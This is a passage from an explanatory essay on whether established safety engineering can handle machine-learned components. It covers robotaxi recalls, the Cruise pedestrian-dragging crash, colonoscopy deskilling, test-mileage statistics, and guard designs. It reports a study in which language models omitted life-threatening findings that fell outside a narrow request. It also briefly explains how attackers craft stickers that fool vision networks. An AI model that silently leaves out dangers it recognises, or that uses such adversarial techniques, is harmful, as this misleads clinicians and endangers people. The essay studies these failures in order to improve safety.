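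So the cars that stopped had mostly completed the first two steps of the handover, detecting their uncertainty and requesting help, but human attention ran short. Koopman called the result an "operational management failure" and said it did not look like a software failure in the cars. The shortage would be the same whether the cars used learned components or hand-written rules, if they requested help equally often. It also shows a drawback of cautious thresholds that the lane-keeping example leaves out, because requests that are rare on average can still arrive together.

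Stopping the cars did not solve the problem either. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown only where it is simple and inexpensive, and stopping a car at a junction does not meet that condition when emergency vehicles need to pass. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, noted that some of the taxis were blocking each other. Staff might have to move them in a particular order, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as a separate case.

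The power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that in an earthquake, flood or fire, hundreds of cars could lose contact with their remote staff and stop in the road. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should now require some proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

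During the power cut, Waymo had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in groups. In January 2026, Smart Cities Dive reported that the company was updating all of its cars to give them more information about regional power cuts. A car that can distinguish a city-wide power cut from a single broken traffic light should send fewer requests for help. The update addresses the known cause of the peak in requests, but a different event could cause another peak.

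### Losing the skill to take over

A person who gets a clear alert and plenty of time must still be able to do the task. Bainbridge argued that operators lose this ability when they only watch the system, and Endsley cites later reports of skill loss among pilots and among drivers of partly automated cars. The copilots of Air France 447 had a related problem, because they had never had the relevant training at high altitude.

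In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Machine-learning systems can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what happened to doctors' unaided performance after they began using such a system.

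Researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, some in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the rest in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for this drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), but the true drop could be small.

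The study was observational and compared different patients at different times. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but their records did not cover everything that could have changed. Comparison with centres that never introduced AI would have helped, because a similar fall there would have pointed to some other cause.

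If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have got used to waiting for the marks on the screen and searched less actively on days without them, rather than lost any skill. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Eye tracking could help to separate the two explanations, as could retesting the same doctors after several weeks without AI. Performance might recover quickly if the cause is a habit of waiting, whereas a lost skill would need retraining.

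Both explanations fit the interaction claim, since neither depends on how the aid works internally. Both also matter for handover, because if the AI system broke down, the hospital would be relying on doctors who do worse without it than they did before it was introduced. The hospital could keep them in practice by scheduling regular examinations without AI, much as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators, but those patients would miss whatever benefit the AI brings. Doctors could practise on recorded examinations instead, although they could not choose where to point the camera.

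## Which failures come from the learning itself?

A doctor who relies too heavily on a computer aid makes much the same mistake whether or not engineers trained the aid on data. The component claim is about the machine's own errors, and six features of machine learning could make it false. Each can cause failures that resemble older software failures. The difference is one of degree if engineers can still find and repair the fault with their existing methods, perhaps with more effort, and one of kind if a method they depend on, such as reading the code, no longer works.

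### Training examples as the specification

According to the National Academies, a conventional component has a written specification, whereas a learned component's specification is its set of training examples. A written requirement to detect motorcycles covers every motorcycle, including one lying on its side after a crash. If nearly all the training photographs show upright motorcycles, they don't establish that a fallen one also counts. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) argues that vision systems cannot cope with familiar objects in unusual poses, and uses the fallen motorcycle as an example of research on the problem.

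The closest conventional failure is a missing requirement, and Cummings also describes an example. A lorry backed slowly towards a driverless shuttle, and the lorry's driver expected the shuttle to back up too. The shuttle had no rule for this situation and could not reverse, so the two collided.

Engineers overlooked something in both cases, which is nothing new, but the repairs differ more. An engineer can give the shuttle a rule for reversing lorries and read the rule to check which lorries it covers. For the motorcycle, the engineer adds photographs of fallen motorcycles, retrains the network, and must then test whether it recognises fallen motorcycles in general or only ones like those in the photographs. The National Academies recommend specifying how much training data a component needs and how the data must vary, for instance in lighting or viewing angle. This would supply part of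 the missing specification, but engineers still need better tools to do it.

### Correlations that nobody chose

Training keeps any pattern that improves the score on the examples, whether or not the pattern would hold elsewhere. Cummings cites a 2019 study by Tom van Dijk and Guido de Croon of networks that estimate distance from a single photograph. The networks relied on how high a car appeared in the image and not on how large it looked. This works on a flat road with a level camera, because distant cars appear higher up. But a small tilt of the camera, as when the car carrying it brakes and the nose dips, moves everything in the image and disturbs the estimates.

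Hand-written programs also use shortcuts that can fail. The rule-based pedestrian detector described earlier looked for symmetrical shapes, and Uber's software in the Tempe crash assumed that pedestrians away from a crosswalk were not crossing. But people chose those assumptions, and a reviewer can find them in the code. Van Dijk and de Croon had to suspect a learned shortcut, then move and resize objects in the images to see whether the estimates changed.

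This is a difference in kind, because reading the component no longer reveals its assumptions. Testing can still expose a shortcut, but only if somebody thinks of the right test. The National Academies say that more research is needed to find practical ways to prevent or detect shortcut learning.

### When the inputs change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a component was trained on and the inputs it receives in use. The National Academies describe a racing drone whose controller learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily outperformed it. The National Academies also report that models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from other scanners.

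A shift can do harm even if every input is of a familiar type, because the mix can change. Take a component that is right on 99.9% of common inputs and 60% of rare ones. If *r* is the share of rare inputs, the total error rate is (1 − *r*) × 0.1% + *r* × 40%. This is what happens to a million inputs when the rare share rises from 0.1% to 1%:

| | Rare share 0.1% | Rare share 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on common inputs | 999 | 990 |
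| Errors on rare inputs | 400 | 4,000 |
| Total errors | 1,399 | 4,990 |
| Total error rate | 0.14% | 0.50% |

The component makes about 3.6 times as many errors, although nothing inside it has changed. An ordinary test could easily miss the danger, because 10,000 inputs with the original mix would include only about ten rare ones. The component would make about 14 errors on that test, compared with about ten for a component that was right on 99.9% of all inputs, and a difference of four could easily be chance.

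At the higher share of rare inputs, work on rare inputs would help more than work on common ones. Cutting the error rate on rare inputs to a tenth of its current value would remove 3,600 of the 4,990 errors, compared with 891 for the same cut on common inputs.

Conventional software can also fail when its surroundings change. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after guidance software reused from Ariane 4 tried to store a value related to horizontal speed that was too large for its allotted space. Engineers could have compared that limit with the planned flight path. A network's limits are much vaguer, and engineers have to estimate them from tests. But engineers can guard against both kinds of failure by using the component only in conditions they have checked. The difference is therefore mostly one of degree, though it can be large.

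### Inputs made to mislead

After researchers put four black and white stickers on a stop sign, a vision network classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, though a person would still see a stop sign. In another experiment Cummings describes, changing a single pixel made a network mislabel an object. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate how each pixel affects the score for each label, then combine small changes that all favour the wrong label.

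Attackers have long used crafted inputs against conventional software, such as a file too long for the memory set aside for it. Once engineers find the faulty line of code, they can add a length check that stops every such file. Retraining a network on signs with stickers may protect it against similar stickers, but engineers usually can't show that no other pattern would fool it. This is a difference in kind, and probably the clearest of the six.

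This vulnerability matters less for accidents than for security, because somebody has to design the attack, and none of the robotaxi recalls discussed here involved an attacker. The stop-sign experiment also tested an image classifier, whereas a car might have a map showing where the stop signs are.

### A change that breaks something else

Engineers call it a regression when a change to software breaks something that used to work. Retraining a neural network can cause regressions because the same parameters contribute to many outputs. Training the network to recognise cyclists better may change how it classifies pedestrians.

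A regression in 2025 caused some of Waymo's robotaxis to drive on after stopping for a school bus, while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo gave its account of the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a stopped car was in the bus's way, and the existing feature then made the car move.

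Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. It updated the cars in November 2025 to prioritise staying stopped for school buses, then filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

The filing doesn't specify whether the new prediction method was learned, but it probably was, since machine learning is now critical for prediction in self-driving cars. The prediction did harm only in combination with an older feature, and two conventional programs can clash in the same way. Engineers try to catch regressions by repeating old tests after every change, which works for both kinds of software. With well-separated conventional code, they can also work out which functions a change could affect, but after retraining a network they have to repeat many more tests.

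The update may not have solved the problem. In a letter described by The Robot Report, the Austin school district counted 19 illegal passings, five of them after Waymo had assured the district of a fix. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. Those later incidents could still have a different cause, such as a failure to recognise the stop arm. The NTSB is separately investigating some of the Austin incidents.

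### The same error in every car

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) also covers six cars that had driven past ramp closure signs in Phoenix a month earlier, five of them on the same day. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles.

The robotaxis ran the same software, so a layout of cones that misled one car was likely to mislead others, whereas seven human drivers might make this mistake for seven different reasons. The filing doesn't give how many cars handled the closure correctly, so we can't tell how consistent the error was.

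Conventional software can also have fleet-wide errors. Every Boeing 737 MAX left the factory with the same flawed flight-control software, MCAS, which had no learned component. Copying a network spreads its errors in the same way as copying a conventional program, so fleet-wide errors are almost no evidence that learned components fail differently. Copying also spreads repairs, and Waymo had updated all of its driverless cars by 29 June.

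But a repair can be incomplete in every car at once. In November 2026, Waymo filed two more recalls, one because its cars entered closed freeway lanes and the other over how they handled junctions where a person directs traffic. California had barred the cars from its freeways a few days earlier, Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. State officials said three cars had entered construction zones on separate occasions and a fourth had tried to get past a police car controlling traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488.

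### Separating learned faults from design faults

Most recall filings describe what a car did without identifying the component responsible, but sometimes the description suggests which one it was. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), this could happen with any of 3,791 vehicles. The car had detected the water, so the fault was in how the system responded, and it looks like an ordinary missing requirement to stop. Waymo's interim remedy was an ordinary restriction that kept the cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high.

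The construction-zone filing gives two possible causes, failing to recognise the zone and giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The recognition failure probably involved a learned component, while the wrong priority could be a design fault. Other descriptions fit either a learning failure or a design fault. *Ads software error may cause crash* (2023) describes a recall of 300 robotaxis made by Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, because they could wrongly predict how articulated buses and lorries would move. The training data may have contained too few of these vehicles, or an engineer may have written code that treated every vehicle as rigid.

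A more serious Cruise accident left a much better record. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over. She survived with severe injuries. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned, including a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The likely sources in this table are partly inferences:

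| Seconds from robotaxi's impact | Event | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The car speeds up as she crosses its lane, because it predicts she will be clear in time | Learned prediction, and a design that relied on it |
| −4.8 | Her predicted path and the other car's are consistent with a collision, but the system doesn't consider one | Missing requirement |
| −2.0 | The system loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently | Perception, probably learned |
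| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, and immediate braking would avoid her | Slow response, source unclear |
| −0.25 | The system commands braking and steering | Late response |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and classifies the collision as a side impact | Collision detection, source unclear |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, a twentieth of a second after stopping | Design rule |

The network correctly predicted that the pedestrian would clear the robotaxi's lane. But the robotaxi sped up towards her, which was inconsistent with California's rule that drivers must slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. An engineer could have made the robotaxi follow that rule whatever the network predicted.

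Cruise had designed its cars to pull out of traffic after some collisions and stay still after others, depending on factors such as the point of impact. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which covered 950 systems, attributes the pullover to the system misclassifying the collision. Exponent also found that the system had failed to detect the woman's location and had gotten its own wrong (Carrier Management, 2024). The car's camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving by then.

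The errors in perception and prediction help explain why the car hit her. The dragging also depended on a design choice. Even with the same errors, a rule that the car stay still until a person had checked the scene would have prevented it. A car stopped in traffic is also a hazard, but Koopman argues that remote staff should at least have had to approve any further movement. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. The system was inadequate for the situation even though nothing in it had broken, like the earlier braking system that missed a pedestrian while meeting its requirements.

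Cruise then made an organisational mistake unrelated to machine learning. According to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, staff tried to show officials the full video without mentioning the dragging. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023.

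### Is learned perception too immature?

Cummings makes a broader case against the component claim, arguing that machine learning does only half of the reasoning that driving requires. Both people and machines can reason bottom-up, building a picture of the world from sensor data. People also reason top-down, using expectations to fill gaps in that picture, such as where a lane marking must run under the snow. She thinks learned systems can't do this, so they do well on clear roads but become brittle as uncertainty grows. More training data can fill one gap at a time, but new sensors and unfamiliar conditions keep creating others.

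In 2021 she therefore placed self-driving cars at level 6 on NASA's nine-level scale of technological readiness. Level 6 means a prototype has worked in a relevant environment, while level 7 requires a realistic one. The cars could not yet work reliably in rain, snow or low sun, or on many roads with faded markings. She concluded that AI should not operate in safety-critical systems without significant human oversight.

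The rating is now out of date for robotaxis within their operating domains. Waymo has thousands of driverless cars, and its chief safety officer said in December 2025 that they had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). A prototype does not have that kind of record. But the figure describes a whole service, with several types of sensor, detailed maps, a restricted area and remote staff. It shows that engineers can build a safe system around learned perception, but it doesn't show that perception alone is mature.

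Cummings's recent work shows how much products vary. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she describes driving cars towards an inflatable dummy at 40 mph about 200 times. One driver-assistance system on the market could not reliably detect a pedestrian. She also argues that no car is truly self-driving while remote operators support it.

Her account of where the cars would struggle has held up better than her rating. Construction cones, police hand signals and flooded roads all require judgment about unusual situations. But the flood recall doesn't fit her theory neatly, because the car detected the water and then responded badly, a mistake a human engineer could also have made when writing a rule. The claim that machine learning fundamentally lacks top-down reasoning is also harder to defend now that general-purpose models can use the context of a request, though they do so unevenly.

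### Hazards outside the question

In June 2026, Kwan Soo Shin tested whether a narrow request makes models leave out dangers they can otherwise report (*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*). Shin gave four models 64 written radiology scenarios, each describing a nodule (a small spot in the lung) and a separate life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. The models received each scenario with three different instructions: to report all significant findings, to give a detailed work-up of the nodule, or to report only the nodule and mention nothing else. Two other language-model runs judged whether each answer included the dangerous finding.

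| Model | All findings | Detailed nodule work-up | Nodule only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% |

Shin counts an omission only if the same model reported the finding in the same scenario when asked for everything, so the omissions can't be explained by a failure to recognise the danger. The results for the strictest instruction are weak evidence of a fault, since the models followed the prompt. The omissions in the middle column are more worrying, because a doctor who asks for details about a nodule has not told the model to leave out a collapsed lung.

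The same thing happened with images. Shin added a star or a faint disc to chest images and asked the models to count pairs of ribs. The two GPT models never mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything, the four models reported it in 79% to 96% of cases. The effect was weaker in 36 driving scenarios, where the hazards were more conspicuous.

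More capable models did not reliably do better. In a smaller set of 24 radiology scenarios, GPT-5 never reported the dangerous finding under either narrow instruction, though only nine of its answers to the work-up request could be compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96%, and in 96% when a separate prompt forbade any safety warning. Shin suggests that companies may differ in how much weight their training gives to following instructions versus reporting dangers.

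People make similar omissions. Shin cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added. A conventional nodule detector would also miss a collapsed lung, but it would do so every time, and the manufacturer could warn users in the manual. With a general-purpose model, a small change in wording can decide whether the collapsed lung appears in its report. This dependence on wording is a new difficulty for anyone specifying or testing the system. A doctor who has seen such findings in the model's earlier reports may also wrongly assume that a report without one means the lung is fine.

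The exact percentages may not carry over to hospitals. Shin generated the written scenarios from templates, used objects that don't occur in real lungs, and relied on language models as the main judges. Both judges, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also among the models tested. Shin rescored Haiku's answers using only GPT-4o mini, and Haiku's main results did not change.

Shin also tested a remedy on GPT-4o mini's reports for 24 scenarios, all of which left out the dangerous finding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received each report with the original description and an instruction to flag anything critical that was missing. It caught all 24 omissions and raised three false alerts on 24 matched scenarios with no hidden danger. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also a learned component, and it had left out about half of the dangerous findings when instructed to work up the nodule.

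## Can established safety engineering handle a component nobody can fully inspect?

In Shin's experiment, a second model caught all 24 of the dangerous omissions in another model's reports. A hospital relying on this checker would need to know how often it misses such omissions. Nobody can learn that by reading the checker's parameters, so the hospital would have to test it. A perfect score on 24 cases is much weaker evidence of a low miss rate than it seems.

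### How much can testing show?

Suppose the checker misses a share *p* of all omissions, independently in each case. Its chance of catching *n* in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it catches all *n*, we can reject with 95% confidence any value of *p* that gives this result less than a 5% chance. The borderline is where (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so the borderline is *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

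For 24 cases, 3/*n* is 12.5%, and the exact figure is 11.7%. A checker that misses one dangerous omission in nine would still get a perfect score on this test about 6% of the time.

The rule also works for hours or miles, and it shows how much failure-free testing a given target needs:

| Target | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 miss per 1,000 omissions | 3,000 omissions |
| Fewer than 1 catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years |
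| Fewer than 10 fatal crashes per billion miles, roughly the US human rate | 300 million miles |
| Fewer than 1 fatal crash per billion miles | 3 billion miles |
| Fewer than 1 fatal crash per 10 billion miles | 30 billion miles |

Nobody can do the test needed to meet the aviation target, because it would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night 342 years. If one of them failed catastrophically, the total would rise from 342,000 aircraft-years to about 541,000. Bloomfield and Rushby's figure is lower but still 115,000 years. They ask for less, using a rule that a system that has run for *n* hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another *n*.

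Bloomfield and Rushby think the public will demand something like the last row of the table even for cars. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, compared with about 3,200 with human drivers. They infer that a realistic target may be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human driving.

The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, so three hundred million miles driven in dry cities would be little evidence of safety in snow. It further assumes that someone can judge each result correctly and that nothing important changes after the tests.

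### Why conventional software passes anyway

All of this applies equally to conventional software, where engineers have to rely on their understanding of the design for the confidence that testing can't provide. Bloomfield and Rushby show how much difference that understanding makes.

Suppose engineers have examined a program's requirements, design and code, and are 95% confident that it contains no faults. If it then runs for *n* hours without failing, they can expect it to run for about 10*n* more. They therefore need 10,000 hours of testing to be confident about the first 100,000 hours of service, when only a few aircraft carry the program. Ten copies can complete that testing in six weeks. The first year of service then provides the evidence for the second, and so on as the fleet grows.

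Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, has criticised this approach because the earliest users face the most risk. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts it when the initial confidence is well founded, but not when a company has only its tests and accumulated mileage to support that confidence.

Engineers cannot start with confidence in a learned component. The National Academies state that engineers cannot inspect the internals of a large network for errors or for gaps in what it has learned. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that mathematical methods can verify some properties of networks with few inputs. But those methods don't work on networks large enough to interpret a street scene, and nobody has a formal specification of a street scene to verify the network against.

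The inability to fully inspect learned components is the strongest reason to doubt the practice claim. Testing alone was never enough to show that a system is safe, and learned components remove much of what engineers relied on to supplement it.

Some researchers try to gain the missing confidence by measuring the component more carefully. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, use the example of an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. A network with more than two million parameters uses images from a wing camera to estimate how far the nose wheel is from the centreline. Conventional software then steers the aircraft.

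Asaadi and his colleagues fit a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, that gives a range of likely errors in the network's estimate rather than just an average. They don't try to explain how the network reaches that estimate. Engineers can use the model to calculate the probability that the aircraft strays further from the centreline than the rules allow, and the aircraft could switch to a backup when that probability gets too high.

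This works best for a component with one numerical output that engineers can check with a tape measure. It also fits well into a conventional safety argument, because the requirement to stay near the centreline is easy to write down. But the probabilities come from data, so the calculated error range may be wrong if the airport repaints its markings or the winter sun sits lower than it did in any test image.

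### What Waymo's record adds

Robotaxis have now driven far enough to test some of the targets in the table. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. These counts are rounded, and some of them follow from the percentages that Waymo publishes:

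| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |

Three serious crashes are few enough that luck could have played a part. But even the highest long-run average compatible with three, about nine, would be 85% below the human figure. Among collisions between vehicles, the advantage is greatest at junctions, with 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. It is smaller in rear-end collisions, with 88 against 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and a robotaxi can do little about a driver who hits it from behind.

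Waymo calculated these figures itself, but from crash reports it must file with the regulator, and other researchers can download the data. The human figures cover all drivers, including drunk ones and those in old cars. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. Waymo adjusts for which parts of a city its cars use but not for the time of day. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

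An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the study's rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so the two comparisons may cover different kinds of crash.

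The record is much weaker evidence about deaths, which Waymo groups with serious injuries. Even if its cars had never been in a fatal crash, 271.3 million miles would only support a rate below about 11 per billion miles, which is roughly the human rate. Expecting fewer deaths when serious injuries fall by 95% is reasonable, but it means inferring from one kind of crash to another. The mileage also comes from many versions of the software. One update made some cars pass stopped school buses, after tens of millions of good miles with no sign of the problem.

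Before each release, Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are safe enough. It later uses the crash record to check whether the safety case was right, and doesn't present the comparison as proof that the cars are safe enough. Aviation uses its service record the same way, but an aircraft maker's safety case can rely on a design that people have read.

Companies can get evidence faster by counting events that fall short of a crash. Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety performance indicators, which are measurements that test smaller claims in a safety case, such as a claim that a company's cars stay at least a metre away from pedestrians. If one car often breaks this rule, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case is probably at fault. Such breaches happen far more often than deaths, so a change in their rate would become visible after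 far fewer miles. The method works only if breaches tend to precede collisions, and it can't reveal a hazard that nobody thought to set up an indicator for.

### Is 97% the right number to compare with one in a billion?

According to an October 2025 report from the US National Academies, the best computer-vision program is right on 97.0% of the images in ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, while safety-critical systems commonly need an error rate of one in a billion. The report concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone can't close this gap.

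The comparison is less exact than it looks. The 97.0% comes from *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) and is top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. Its first guess was right 84.3% of the time. A car needs the first guess to be right, because it can't brake sensibly based on a list of five possible objects. The network is also old, and Google's CoCa got 91% of its first guesses right in 2022.

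The units don't match either, because the network's error rate is per image, like SMIRK's 7%, while an aviation target is per flight hour. The report gives its one-in-a-billion figure without a unit. SMIRK's detector processes 36,000 images an hour. If every error caused a catastrophe, a detector working at that rate would need an error rate of about 3 in 100 trillion images to meet the aviation target, which would make the gap far wider than the report suggests.

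Most image classification errors don't cause catastrophes. Many ImageNet errors are confusions between dog breeds. A car also gets many chances to see the same person. Suppose it hits a pedestrian only if it misses her in 20 images in a row, and it misses 3% of images. If the misses were independent, the chance of 20 in a row would be about 1 in 10³⁰. If whatever hides her in one image hides her in all of them, the chance is still 3%. We can't tell from the accuracy figure which of these is closer to the truth.

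The report's conclusion holds despite these problems, because no current detector comes close to the aviation target on any reasonable conversion and engineers can't show that a detector's errors are independent. The National Academies therefore want engineers to design systems that are safer than their learned components. They say this requires "a new engineering discipline" that combines machine learning with systems engineering.

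The report's proposals look more like a large extension of safety engineering than a replacement for it. Some, such as adding radar and lidar for when the camera fails and adding mechanisms that detect faults, use methods with which engineers have built reliable systems from unreliable parts for decades. The proposals for specifying training data and for getting components to report their own uncertainty are newer, and they address the causes of learned errors described in the previous section. The report also says that machine-learning researchers mostly study components in isolation and have little contact with safety engineers, which would be a reason to train people differently even if every technique they needed already existed.

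### Treating the learned part as untrusted

Bloomfield and Rushby rely more on the older techniques. They design the system to tolerate the learned component's faults, with a guard to catch unsafe output. The safety case then depends mostly on the guard, which engineers can build and inspect in the conventional way.

They point out that industry already uses bought-in software it can't fully inspect. A company that buys an operating system, for example, may never see how its supplier designed or tested it. Engineers call such products "software of uncertain pedigree" and use them in critical systems by limiting the damage they can do. Someone who can't inspect a component because its supplier keeps it secret is in much the same position as someone who can't because it has a billion parameters, except that the supplier could in principle open its files to an inspector.

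A guard is well suited to a drone with a learned controller. Suppose the drone is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can locate the drone, and a conventional guidance system can turn it around at the edge. The learned controller can then be allowed to do anything inside the block. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest looking for ways to make other problems resemble this one. For example, a driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track needs much simpler perception than one that shares a street.

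A guard can improve safety enormously on paper. Suppose that a learned component fails once in 1,000 demands, and that the guard misses one failure in 10,000. If the two are independent, both fail together once in

1,000 × 10,000 = 10 million demands.

Suppose that 1% of the component's failures come from conditions that also defeat the guard, such as thick fog. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In a million demands, the component fails 1,000 times. Ten of those failures get past the guard because of the shared cause, and the guard's ordinary misses add about 0.1. The system now fails about once in 100,000 demands, a hundred times as often as in the first calculation.

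| Share of component failures that also defeat the guard | System fails about once in |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000,000 demands |
| 0.01% | 5,000,000 demands |
| 0.1% | 900,000 demands |
| 1% | 100,000 demands |
| 10% | 10,000 demands |

Once shared failures dominate, making the guard better at catching other failures hardly helps. With a 1% share, a guard that was ten times better at catching everything else would still leave the system failing about once in 100,000 demands. It would help more to make the guard less like the component, for instance by giving it another kind of sensor.

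Engineers will also find it hard to tell which row of the table a real system belongs in. By the 3/*n* rule, to show that the guard misses fewer than 1% of the component's failures, they must see it catch 300 of them in a row. At one failure per 1,000 demands, that takes 300,000 demands, which is a lot of testing but possible. To show that the guard misses fewer than 0.01%, they need 30,000 failures and 30 million demands. This is why Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers can establish modest confidence in independence but never confirm it outright.

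### Twenty-seven programs

Independence can fail even when people work hard to achieve it. In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make conventional software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking the majority result. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written this way fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

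Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each version passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed.

But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed. Programmers who had not copied from each other made mistakes in the same parts of the geometry because those parts were hard.

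The programmers were students and the task was unusual, so the factor of ten may not apply to other projects. Extra versions may still be useful, since most failures affected only one version. But the experiment showed that separate teams don't guarantee independent failures, so anyone who multiplies two failure rates together needs evidence that the failures are independent.

There is no obvious reason to expect better from neural networks. Two companies may collect their own images and train their own networks, but both will have few photographs of a person lying in the road at night. Bloomfield and Rushby also doubt that any set of test cases would have included the Cruise accident, in which a pedestrian was thrown under the wheels. They add that engineers seem to keep finding new rare cases, however many they collect.

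### Guards that also have to see

Common-cause failure is most troublesome when the guard has to recognise things. A robotaxi's learned planner might propose a path, and a conventional guard could use simple physics to check that the path doesn't hit anybody. But the guard needs people's positions, which usually come from the same learned perception that the planner uses. If perception misses a pedestrian, the planner drives towards her and the guard doesn't reject the path. In the table's terms, nearly all failures caused by perception are shared.

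Engineers can avoid this by giving the guard its own, much simpler sensors. A radar that triggers the brakes when something solid is close ahead doesn't need to identify the object. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* argues that engineers could give strong assurance for such a system within narrow limits, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. The US will require automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks by September 2029.

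A simple emergency-braking guard covers only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems helped prevent rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. Such a guard also brakes hard and late, sometimes for no good reason, and may cause the car behind to run into the braking car. Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had switched off in the Tempe car, was a guard of this kind.

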